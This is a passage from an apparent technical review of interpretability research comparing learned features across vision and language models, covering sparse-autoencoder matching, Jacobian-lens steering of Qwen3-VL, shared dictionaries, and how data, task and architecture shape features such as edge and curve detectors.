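On COCO, counting only the last layers sharply lowers the scores within a modality but not those between modalities, although each feature then has far fewer candidates to match. Cornet and colleagues concluded that most of what vision and text encoders share is in their last layers. The scores show that the last layers are enough to find this shared content, but they are weaker evidence that the earlier layers share little, because those layers have no separate score and the weights may favour late layers if activations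 are larger there.

A correlation of 0.2 is well above chance. With more than 118,000 COCO pairs, the best of 8,192 unrelated features would reach only about 0.01, assuming roughly bell-shaped activations. But a correlation of 0.2 means one feature accounts for only 4% of the variance in the other, so many of these matches could be between related but different things, like skis and snow.

Surprisingly, training on captions hardly raises the score. In the last layer, DINOv2's features match BERT's (0.216) about as well as CLIP's vision features match its text features (0.220). The two sides of SigLIP2 score only 0.153 and 0.062, even though the model is very good at matching pictures with captions.

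The choice of image-caption pairs affects the image-to-text score more than the size of the encoders does. With the same encoders, the score falls from 0.213 with COCO's captions, which people wrote for each picture, to 0.119 with captions taken from the web. Smaller versions of the encoders scored about the same as the large ones.

### What the matched features respond to

To find out which features match, Cornet and colleagues defined a second measure, called comparative sharedness. If a feature's best correlations with models A and B are $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$, and *S* is its total activation, the measure is

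$$\Delta=S\,(\rho_A^2-\rho_B^2)$$

Squaring the correlations favours features with at least one strong match. The squares of 0.6 and 0.4 differ by 0.20, while the squares of 0.3 and 0.1 differ by 0.08. To compare two groups of models, the measure uses the lowest correlation in the first group and the highest in the second.

The researchers ranked the 8,192 features in the last layer of CLIP's vision encoder by how much better they matched two text encoders than three vision models trained without text. The top 81 included features for rooms of a house, types of vehicle, children in particular situations, old photographs, and pets doing unusual things such as wearing a tie. In a second ranking, the researchers looked for features that CLIP shares with other vision encoders trained on captions, but not with the three models trained without text. This list was similar, but also included features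 for geographical regions. One feature responded to horses, skis, bicycles and jet skis, which look very different but are all things people ride.

Sixteen features were in the top 81 of both rankings, whereas chance would produce about one. Some of this overlap is automatic, because both rankings use the same weights and subtract the match with the same three vision models.

Comparative sharedness is also designed to find features that the purely visual models lack, so it shows what captions may teach a vision model but not what a purely visual model shares with a language model. The study included no convolutional networks like InceptionV1, because their large activation maps would require very large SAEs.

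### Sparse features and dense activations

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose an explanation for why separately trained models agree. In their account, each object has a few attributes, and a model represents the object by adding up one direction for each attribute. The attributes depend only on the object, while the directions and their strengths differ between models. If this is right, the sparse features that an SAE extracts should agree more closely between models than the original dense activations do.

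The test covered 30 sets of representations from text, image and caption-trained models. The mutual nearest-neighbour score, with ten neighbours, was computed on random samples of 1,000 COCO pairs, once from the dense activations and once from the sparse features. The sparse features usually scored higher, especially between modalities, and most exceptions involved two models of the same modality.

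With 100 neighbours instead of ten, the sparse features consistently scored lower. Bangachev and colleagues attribute this to agreement being local, since 100 neighbours are already a tenth of the sample. Some of the gain with ten neighbours may also come simply from the SAE subtracting a learned average from the activations. Subtracting the mean from the dense activations and rescaling them raised agreement for nearly every pair of models.

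The nearest-neighbour score doesn't pair individual features, but a separate test does. If the matrices $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ hold two models' sparse features, with one row per item and one column per feature, the test finds the renumbering Π of the second model's features that gives the best overall match:

$$\mathrm{corr}(Z_1,Z_2)=\max_{\Pi}\frac{\langle Z_1,\,Z_2\Pi\rangle}{\lVert Z_1\rVert\,\lVert Z_2\rVert}$$

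Suppose one feature in the vision model fires on pictures 1 and 2 and another on pictures 3 and 4, and the language model has two features that fire on the corresponding captions. The best match score is then 1. If captions 2 and 3 swap places, the score is still 0.5, because it uses the most favourable pairing of features. Bangachev and colleagues therefore compared the real score with the scores for shuffled items and found that it was thousands of standard deviations higher.

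This result rules out independence between the two sets of features. But independence is easy to reject when each model has thousands of features, because a modest correlation in a small share of them could produce a difference of many standard deviations. The result doesn't show how many features match, or which ones.

### Directions defined by their effect on the output

Features can also be compared by their effect on the output. A word or class name then links the two models, so no captions are needed. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) used what they call the Jacobian lens, the tool that had revealed unwritten words such as "halfway" in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

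The lens gives each word *t* a direction in layer ℓ:

$$\mathbf{v}_t=J_\ell^{\top}\mathbf{u}_t$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the direction in the last layer that raises the word's logit, and $J_\ell$ describes how a small change in layer ℓ affects the last layer, averaged over many inputs. Moving the activations along $\mathbf{v}_t$ therefore makes the model more likely to produce the word, at that point or later. In an image classifier, the output weights of a class replace $\mathbf{u}_t$.

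The two models' directions are in different coordinates, so the researchers looked for a rotation that maps one set onto the other. For example, suppose "dog" is (1, 0) and "cat" is (0.8, 0.6) in one model, while they are (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8) in the other. A quarter turn maps the first pair onto the second. If a third word is (0, 1) in the first model, the same turn gives (−1, 0) as its predicted direction in the second. A rotation preserves every angle, so it can work well only if both models arrange the words similarly. An unrestricted linear map could stretch the space to make up for differences.

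### Making a model see an elephant

Murphy and Brostow first tried this on Qwen3-VL-2B, which takes both images and text. They used 1,446 words to fit a rotation from a language model's vectors to the vectors that represent image patches in Qwen3-VL. They then took the language model's direction for "elephant", subtracted its direction for "dog", rotated the result and added it to the vector for every patch in a photograph of a dog. The words used to fit the rotation did not include "elephant" or "dog".

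Qwen3-VL named the new object 87% of the time across 24 such pairs of objects and four language models, three of them trained only on text. It did so 99% of the time with its own directions for the same words. The best unrestricted linear map reached 84%. A rotation fitted to GloVe vectors, which are built only from counts of which words occur together, reached 51%, so these counts alone capture a good deal of the shared arrangement.

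When the researchers put two dog photographs side by side and changed only the patches of one, Qwen3-VL's answers placed the new object in that half alone in 92% of cases. A rotation fitted to shuffled words never had this effect. The model also answered questions about the object, such as whether it had wheels. Where the answers for a dog and the new object differed, it answered as it would for a real photograph of the new object 74% of the time. Writing the new word in the prompt produced such answers only 17% to 21% of the time.

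However, with the direction added, Qwen3-VL also named the new object in 38% of unrelated photographs and 26% of plain grey images, so the direction doesn't act only on what is in the picture.

This experiment also shows how much captioned pictures can limit a comparison. Using the same 512 words, the researchers fitted one rotation to the output directions and another to average activations, which on the vision side came from captioned photographs. Qwen3-VL named the new object 80% of the time with the first rotation and 41% with the second. In a further test with pictures cropped to single objects, the gap was much smaller (58% against 47%), so most of the original gap came from clutter in the photographs.

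### Classifiers that never saw text

Qwen3-VL was trained on images and text together, and the directions for its image patches are calculated through its language model. The transfer therefore doesn't show that directions match between separately trained models. To test this, Murphy and Brostow used 19 vision transformers trained only to sort photographs into numbered ImageNet classes. They fitted each rotation on just under 600 class names and tested it on 120 others.

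Rotated directions from language models made the odds of the intended class relative to the other classes about 20 times higher, and directions from the classifiers had a similar effect on the language models. The effect was positive for all 437 pairs of models and close to zero when names were shuffled. On a logarithmic scale, however, the effect was 20% to 23% of that of the receiving model's own direction. Unrestricted linear maps did little better, at 23% to 27%.

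The match is also stronger for categories than for individual classes. The logits of closely related classes rose about two-thirds as much as the target's. The target's logit rose more than those of all its related classes in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance.

The method failed for some vision models. Adding a simple classifier to DINOv2 and DINOv3 produced output directions that agreed with language models less than those from vision models with random weights. The activations of DINOv2 and DINOv3 did agree with language models. In CLIP and SigLIP2, most of the agreement came from the text side. Agreement in output directions may therefore require a vision model that learned to name things. Even the classifiers trained without text learned human categories, because ImageNet's classes come from WordNet.

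### When the method rewards sharing

Researchers can also train a dictionary to contain shared features, instead of looking for matches afterwards. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) does this for a DINO vision model and CLIP's image and text encoders. The dictionary has a separate encoder and decoder for each of the three, so a feature can have a different direction in each. The method therefore does not assume that a concept has the same direction for images and text, an assumption Lee and colleagues criticized.

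SPARC encourages models to share features in two ways. It trains each model's feature values to reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own. It also adds up the models' scores for each feature and activates the features with the highest totals in all the models. Suppose a picture gives two features the scores 5 and 1, its caption gives them 2 and 3, and only one feature may be active. The totals are 7 and 4, so both models use the first feature, although the caption alone would have selected the second.

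To measure agreement, the researchers took the 50 test items that most activated a feature in each model and counted the labels of the pictures. For each label, they noted the smaller and the larger of two models' counts, then divided the total of the smaller counts by the total of the larger ones. Counts of 30 cats and 20 sofas in one model and 30 cats and 20 dogs in the other give an overlap of 30/70, or 0.43. The average overlaps were:

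| How SPARC selects active features | With reconstruction across models | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly for all models | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Separately for each model | 0.26 | 0.17 |

The overlap of 0.80 is weak evidence that the models share these features on their own, because joint selection forces a feature to be available for the same items in every model. The items that activate it most will therefore tend to overlap even if one model would not have used the feature. Training SPARC on mismatched pictures and captions would show how much overlap joint selection produces by itself.

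Joint selection made much less difference on a task that it doesn't directly reward. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used text to highlight objects in pictures through the DINO model, then measured how well the highlighted areas covered the real objects. The score was 0.143 with joint selection and 0.129 with separate selection, which suggests that the separately selected features already contained much of the useful correspondence. The language features also came from CLIP, which had learned from pictures.

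Other methods have the same problem. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes training the link between a vision encoder and a language model so that image tokens fit the language model's existing SAE features. After this training, the most active features corresponded to something visible in the picture more than three times as often. This shows that text features can describe images, but also that they did so much less well before the training.

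A shared dictionary may also translate well between models even if its features mean different things in each. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* tests translation and shared meaning separately and reports that training for one does not reliably produce the other. To check its measure, the researchers showed people pictures that activated a feature in one domain and asked which of two other sets came from the corresponding feature in another domain. The odds of a correct answer were 2.75 times as high for features that scored well on the measure as for features trained without any alignment.

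### Which families have counterparts?

The evidence for matched features is strongest for objects and animals, because the rotated directions change which object a model names, even in classifiers that never saw text. For scenes, such as the rooms of a house, the evidence is correlational, and the clearest examples come from CLIP. Actions may be a third family, though the evidence shows only a similar arrangement and doesn't establish that single features match. Murphy and Brostow found that eight video classifiers trained without text, including a purely convolutional one, arrange the directions for 40 actions somewhat as language models do.

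These comparisons have not matched any of the best-understood vision families, such as edge, curve and high-low frequency detectors, or any language features for syntax, position or single tokens. Counterparts may still exist, because the methods would probably miss them. Captions rarely mention edges, summary vectors discard positions, and ImageNet has no "curve" class. Previous-token features are an exception, since a still image has no previous token.

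Researchers could test whether curve features match by drawing thousands of arcs and pairing each with an exact description that includes its angle. A language model's feature for the word "curve" would probably match the vision model's whole family of curve detectors rather than any single one, because it would fire regardless of the angle. To match a single detector, a language model would need a feature for curves at one particular angle.

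## Do the differences come from the data, the task or the architecture?

The data explain much of the difference in what features respond to, including why vision models have edge and curve detectors while language models have single-token features. The architecture explains some families of features, including position features. The output features of language models probably come from their task, but no experiment has fully separated the effect of the task from that of the data.

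Comparing InceptionV1 with GPT-2 can't settle the question, because the two models differ in data, task and architecture. Vision transformers help to separate these factors, because they can learn the same task from the same photographs as a convolutional network, but their architecture is close to that of a language model.

### What convolution builds in

A convolutional network has a copy of every feature at every position because its architecture forces it to. Suppose neuron *a* at position **p** feeds neuron *b* at position **q** with the weight $w_{ab}(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{q})$. Moving both neurons by the same shift **s** leaves the weight unchanged:

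$$w_{ab}(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{s},\,\mathbf{q}+\mathbf{s})=w_{ab}(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{q})$$

A filter that slides over a grid of 112 × 112 positions replaces 12,544 neurons with identical weights. As Olah and colleagues explain, a fully connected network, in which every neuron has its own weight for every pixel, has to learn each copy of a filter separately. When such a network learns a visual task, its first layer fills up with Gabor filters at different positions, angles and scales. Convolution removes the need for copies at different positions, but the network still learns copies at different angles and scales. Convolution therefore explains why one filter can cover the whole image, but not why the filter detects edges.

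The network that Olah and colleagues built with rotated copies learned from ImageNet, as InceptionV1 had, and still developed curve detectors and several other familiar families of features. Since the data and the task stayed the same, this also suggests that these features don't depend on the details of InceptionV1's design.

Networks can learn through training much of what convolution builds in. Gruver and colleagues found that convolutional networks and transformers of equal accuracy did not differ significantly in how consistently their outputs responded to small shifts of the image. Larger models, more data and better training methods improved consistency more than an architectural change designed for that purpose. They also trained a vision transformer further on rotated handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.14% of them, compared with 0.68% to 2.28% for networks with rotation built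 into their design.

Convolutional networks and transformers both share weights across positions, so weight sharing doesn't distinguish vision models from language models. A transformer's MLP layers apply the same weights to every token, whether the token is a word or an image patch. The main differences between the architectures are that a convolutional filter uses only nearby inputs, while an attention head can use distant tokens, and that a transformer usually needs explicit information about each token's position.

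### Vision transformers on the same photographs

Early studies compared whole layers instead of features. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) used CKA to compare vision transformers with ResNets. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the first quarter of a transformer's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The transformer's remaining layers had no close match.

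Part of the difference comes from attention. Even in a transformer's lowest layers, some heads combine information from across the image. The heads that attended to nearby patches resembled early ResNet layers most, and the similarity fell steadily for heads that attended further away. Most of the models studied were trained on 300 million images. When large transformers were trained only on ImageNet, their early layers did not learn to attend locally, and the models performed much worse. Transformers therefore seem to need a lot of data to learn the local processing that convolution imposes.

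Training can also make the two architectures' representations more similar. *The Geometry of Self-supervised Learning Models and its Impact on Transfer Learning* (2022) compared a small vision transformer with a ResNet of similar size. Before training, the ResNet represented all images in nearly the same way, while the transformer's representations were more spread out. After training without labels, the two had similar equivariant representations.

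The best evidence for which features the architectures share comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. It estimates which earlier features activate a transformer's detector for upward-arching curves. Colour-contrast features feed a line detector, line detectors feed a simple curve detector, and curve and line detectors feed the final one. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors from similar parts. But the method averages each feature over all patches of the picture, so it can't show whether the lines and simple curves have to lie along the arc, as they do in InceptionV1.

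Boundary detectors also have close counterparts in DINOv2. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on the model, then measured how much each feature contributed to simple classifiers for different tasks. The 50 features most useful for dividing a picture into objects all followed outlines. The features most useful for judging depth fell into three main groups, which responded to perspective lines, shadows and abrupt changes in fine detail. The last group resembles InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors, although the researchers identified it by filtering images and did not trace its weights.

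Edges, colours, textures, curves and boundaries therefore appear in both convolutional networks and transformers, and frequency transitions probably do too. It is less clear whether transformers have as many rotated copies of all these features, since Bruintjes and colleagues found less rotation equivariance in transformers than in convolutional networks.

Vision transformers also have some features that are more like those in language models than those in InceptionV1. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* used a test that Voita and colleagues developed for language models, which compares how often a feature fires at each position with how often it fires overall. In early layers, the test found features for particular rows, columns and patches, which together covered the whole picture. The same test finds position features in language models. The likely cause is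 the architecture, because both kinds of transformer receive position information along with their tokens.

DINOv2 has another family of features that depends on its architecture. The version that Fel and colleagues studied has four register tokens, extra tokens that don't correspond to any image patch. Hundreds of features were active only on these tokens, and the ones the researchers inspected responded to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur and lens effects. A network without such tokens might still represent lighting, but it would have to do so elsewhere.

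Architecture seems to have little effect on how widely a model's concepts recur in other models. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* extracted 50 dimensions from each model's next-to-last layer and scored how closely they matched dimensions in the other models. Among 64 classifiers trained on ImageNet, architecture had no significant effect on the average score. It accounted for an estimated 7% of the variation, but the margin of error extended to 29%, so a moderate effect remains possible.

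Language models give a similar picture, since the features of Mamba and a transformer matched nearly as well as those of two training runs of the same transformer. Researchers can also now trace circuits in vision transformers with tools developed for language models. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses transcoders, small networks that imitate an MLP layer using sparse features. Each feature adds a vector to the residual stream, and later features read from the stream. If feature *j* has activation $z_j$ and writes along $\mathbf{d}_j$, and feature *i* reads along $\mathbf{e}_i$, the direct contribution of *j* to *i* is

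$$c_{j\to i}=z_j\,(\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{e}_i)$$

For example, a feature with an activation of 2 that writes along (0.6, 0.8) contributes 2 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 2 to a feature that reads along (1, 0.5). The formula applies only when the later feature is among the 1,024 strongest, because the transcoder sets the rest to zero. Using one method for both kinds of transformer would at least ensure that differences between their circuits don't come from using different methods.

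### What the training task changes

Training a network to classify images doesn't favor keeping information that is irrelevant to the label. InceptionV1, for instance, merges left-facing and right-facing dog heads, since both lead to the same label. But how much a network discards also depends on its architecture. Raghu and colleagues found that the final layer of a vision transformer keeps spatial information that the final layer of a ResNet mostly loses, even though both were classifiers. They linked the difference partly to how each network produces its label. The transformers use a separate token for this, so the patch tokens can stay tied to their own parts of the image.

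A classifier may also keep a feature that has little to do with what a label means. In the transformer studied in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, features for graffiti, containers and wheels all feed a feature for freight cars. Graffiti contributes because many freight cars in ImageNet have it. The researchers removed one misleading feature for each of seven classes, and the model got better at telling pictures of the real object from pictures with only the misleading cue. Its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

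Changing the task does not seem to change the broad kinds of feature much. The same study sorted features from a supervised classifier, DINOv2 and CLIP into categories such as colour, texture, shape and object, and the proportion in each category changed from layer to layer in similar ways across the three models. However, the models also had different training data, and the comparison could miss differences between individual features because people chose the categories.

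*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* isolates the effect of the task better by comparing 25 ResNets with the same design and training images. The networks that learned to classify objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, followed by those trained on three-dimensional, geometric and two-dimensional tasks. The type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation. Part of this effect may come from the comparison group, since many of its 162 models had also learned to recognize objects. Smaller changes, such as adding captions to training without labels, had no significant effect, though these comparisons involved only nine or ten models each.

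### Output features in image models

Some features in vision models are easier to describe by their effect on the output. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* passed each feature's direction through the model's output weights to see which classes it favoured. The paper found this especially informative in the late layers. Similarly, prediction neurons appear in the later layers of GPT-2.

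A classifier labels what is already in the picture, so a feature that responds to freight cars and a feature that promotes the label "freight car" should be active on almost the same pictures. A language model has to predict the next token, which is not yet in its input. A feature that promotes "aluminum" is therefore most useful just before the word appears, when there is no "aluminum" to detect. Next-token prediction can thus explain why output features stand out in language models even if classifiers have them too.

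It can be hard to decide which description fits a feature. For many ImageNet classes, one of the features that contributed most to a classifier built on DINOv2 was active everywhere except on the object. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features. They stop firing when the object is removed from the picture, so they aren't simply background detectors. They resemble output features because they provide evidence for the class, but they must have formed for some other reason, since DINOv2 learned without class labels and the researchers added the classifier afterwards.

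Image generators come closer to language models in this respect, because they also have to generate content. Olson and colleagues used sparse-autoencoder features to steer the pictures that Stable Diffusion generates. *DifFRACT* (2026) traced candidate circuits in diffusion transformers and tested them by intervening on features for object placement, style and the combination of concepts. These features clearly affect the output, but they may also respond to the input, because a diffusion model receives a noisy version of the picture it is producing. A feature for a dog may both detect a half-formed dog and help to complete it. One way to separate the two roles would be to look at the earliest steps, when the picture is almost pure noise and there is little to detect.

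### Edges from photographs alone

For edge detectors, the data are a better explanation than the task or the architecture. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that one can obtain Gabor-like filters with no labels and no deep network. They looked for a set of patterns $\phi_i$ that could rebuild small patches of natural photographs while using only a few patterns at a time. Their method minimized a quantity of the form

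$$E=\sum_{x}\Big(I(x)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

Here *I*(*x*) is the brightness of pixel *x*, $a_i$ is the strength of pattern *i*, and *S* penalizes strong or numerous patterns. This is nearly the same loss that sparse autoencoders use, applied to pixels instead of activations. The learned patterns were short edges and stripes at many angles, positions and scales.

Some of this structure follows from a symmetry of photographs. On average, how strongly two pixels vary together depends on the displacement between them and not on where they are. Let *C*(*d*) be the covariance of two pixels separated by *d*. Ignoring the borders, applying the table of covariances to a wave gives

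$$\sum_y C(x-y)\,e^{iky}=\Big(\sum_d C(d)\,e^{-ikd}\Big)e^{ikx}$$

The term in brackets doesn't depend on *x*, so the table rescales the wave without changing its shape. Waves are therefore the natural components for photographs, as they are for the months of the year in Karkada and colleagues' theory of word statistics. The symmetry alone would give waves spanning the whole picture, but the sparsity penalty favours shorter pieces, because an edge usually occupies only part of a picture and a few local patterns can describe it.

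Pixel values vary smoothly between neighbours, but tokens are discrete, and a model can't interpolate between "on" and "dog" as it can between two shades of grey. In text, the symmetry that produces waves holds only within certain groups of words, such as months and historical years. These differences help to explain why early layers contain features for edges in vision models and for individual tokens in language models.

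Changing the collection of photographs matters much less. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, classifiers trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes and on a much larger version had similar scores. Seven CLIP models trained on different web collections varied less than seven models chosen at random. Only drastically restricting the data had a clear effect. In a group of four networks that differed only in their data, one trained solely on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on diverse objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. All these networks still learned from images, so the results are little guide to the effect of replacing images with text.

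### Why training runs can choose different features

Two networks may learn different features of the same kind even when the data, task and architecture are fixed. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied this in small networks that learned to combine the elements of a group, a set of operations such as the rotations of a clock hand or the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two operations *a* and *b*, the network has to output the single operation that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

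By their account, the networks first turn each operation into a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. The MLP layer multiplies the two matrices, and the output weights compare the product with every possible answer. For a clock with *n* hours, the matrices are rotations, and the score for answer *c* is

$$2\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{n}$$

The whole number *k* is the frequency. On a 12-hour clock, nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. That answer scores 2 whether *k* is 1 or 5, while three o'clock scores 1.73 when *k* is 1 and −1.73 when *k* is 5. Either frequency is enough to find the right answer, but a network that adds both scores separates the two answers much more clearly, giving two o'clock 4 and three o'clock 0.

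Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found evidence of this method in all of them. In one network trained on the rearrangements of five objects, they removed the part of the MLP activations that held the product of the most important matrices. The loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. The multiplication is the least complete part of their account, because they worked out how the ReLU neurons perform it only in the simplest case.

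The types of matrix that the networks used varied with the random seed. In 50 runs on the rearrangements of five objects, most networks used two types, but some used more. Two types were especially common and one never appeared, so the variation was not completely random. The networks did not always use the types with the fewest dimensions. Transformers consistently used fewer types than MLPs did, despite having more parameters, so the architecture also had an influence.

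Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, in which networks share general principles but apply them through somewhat arbitrary features. Under strong universality, the same features would form every time. In the terms used for vision and language models, these networks share a kind of feature family but not always its members. Similarly, two vision networks might each learn ten curve detectors spaced 36° apart, with one set rotated 18° from the other, so that no detector in one network has the same preferred angle as a detector in the other. But real images and texts are much less symmetrical than these artificial tasks, and may leave less room for arbitrary choices.

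### Separating the data from the task

A vision transformer and a language model can have nearly the same architecture but still differ in data and task. To separate these two effects, researchers could train one transformer to predict pictures piece by piece and another to predict text, then look for the same families of features in both. If the picture model also had features for the previous piece and features that prepare the next one, those families would come from next-token prediction and not from language. Researchers could also keep the text but change the task, by training a transformer only to sort texts by topic. If it had features for words and grammar but few output features, the word and grammar features would come from the data and the output features from the task.

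Entropy neurons would be a good first test, because vision transformers, unlike InceptionV1, usually have a LayerNorm just before their output. A transformer that classifies photographs could therefore adjust its confidence by the same mechanism as a language model. If entropy neurons formed in such a transformer, their absence from InceptionV1 would be due to its architecture rather than its images or task.

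It is also unclear why some neurons are easier to interpret than others. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes vision transformers as more polysemantic than convolutional networks, citing earlier work. This would suggest that InceptionV1's neurons are relatively clean because of its architecture. But the study's own blind test compared neurons only with sparse-autoencoder features from the same transformer, and included no convolutional network or language model.
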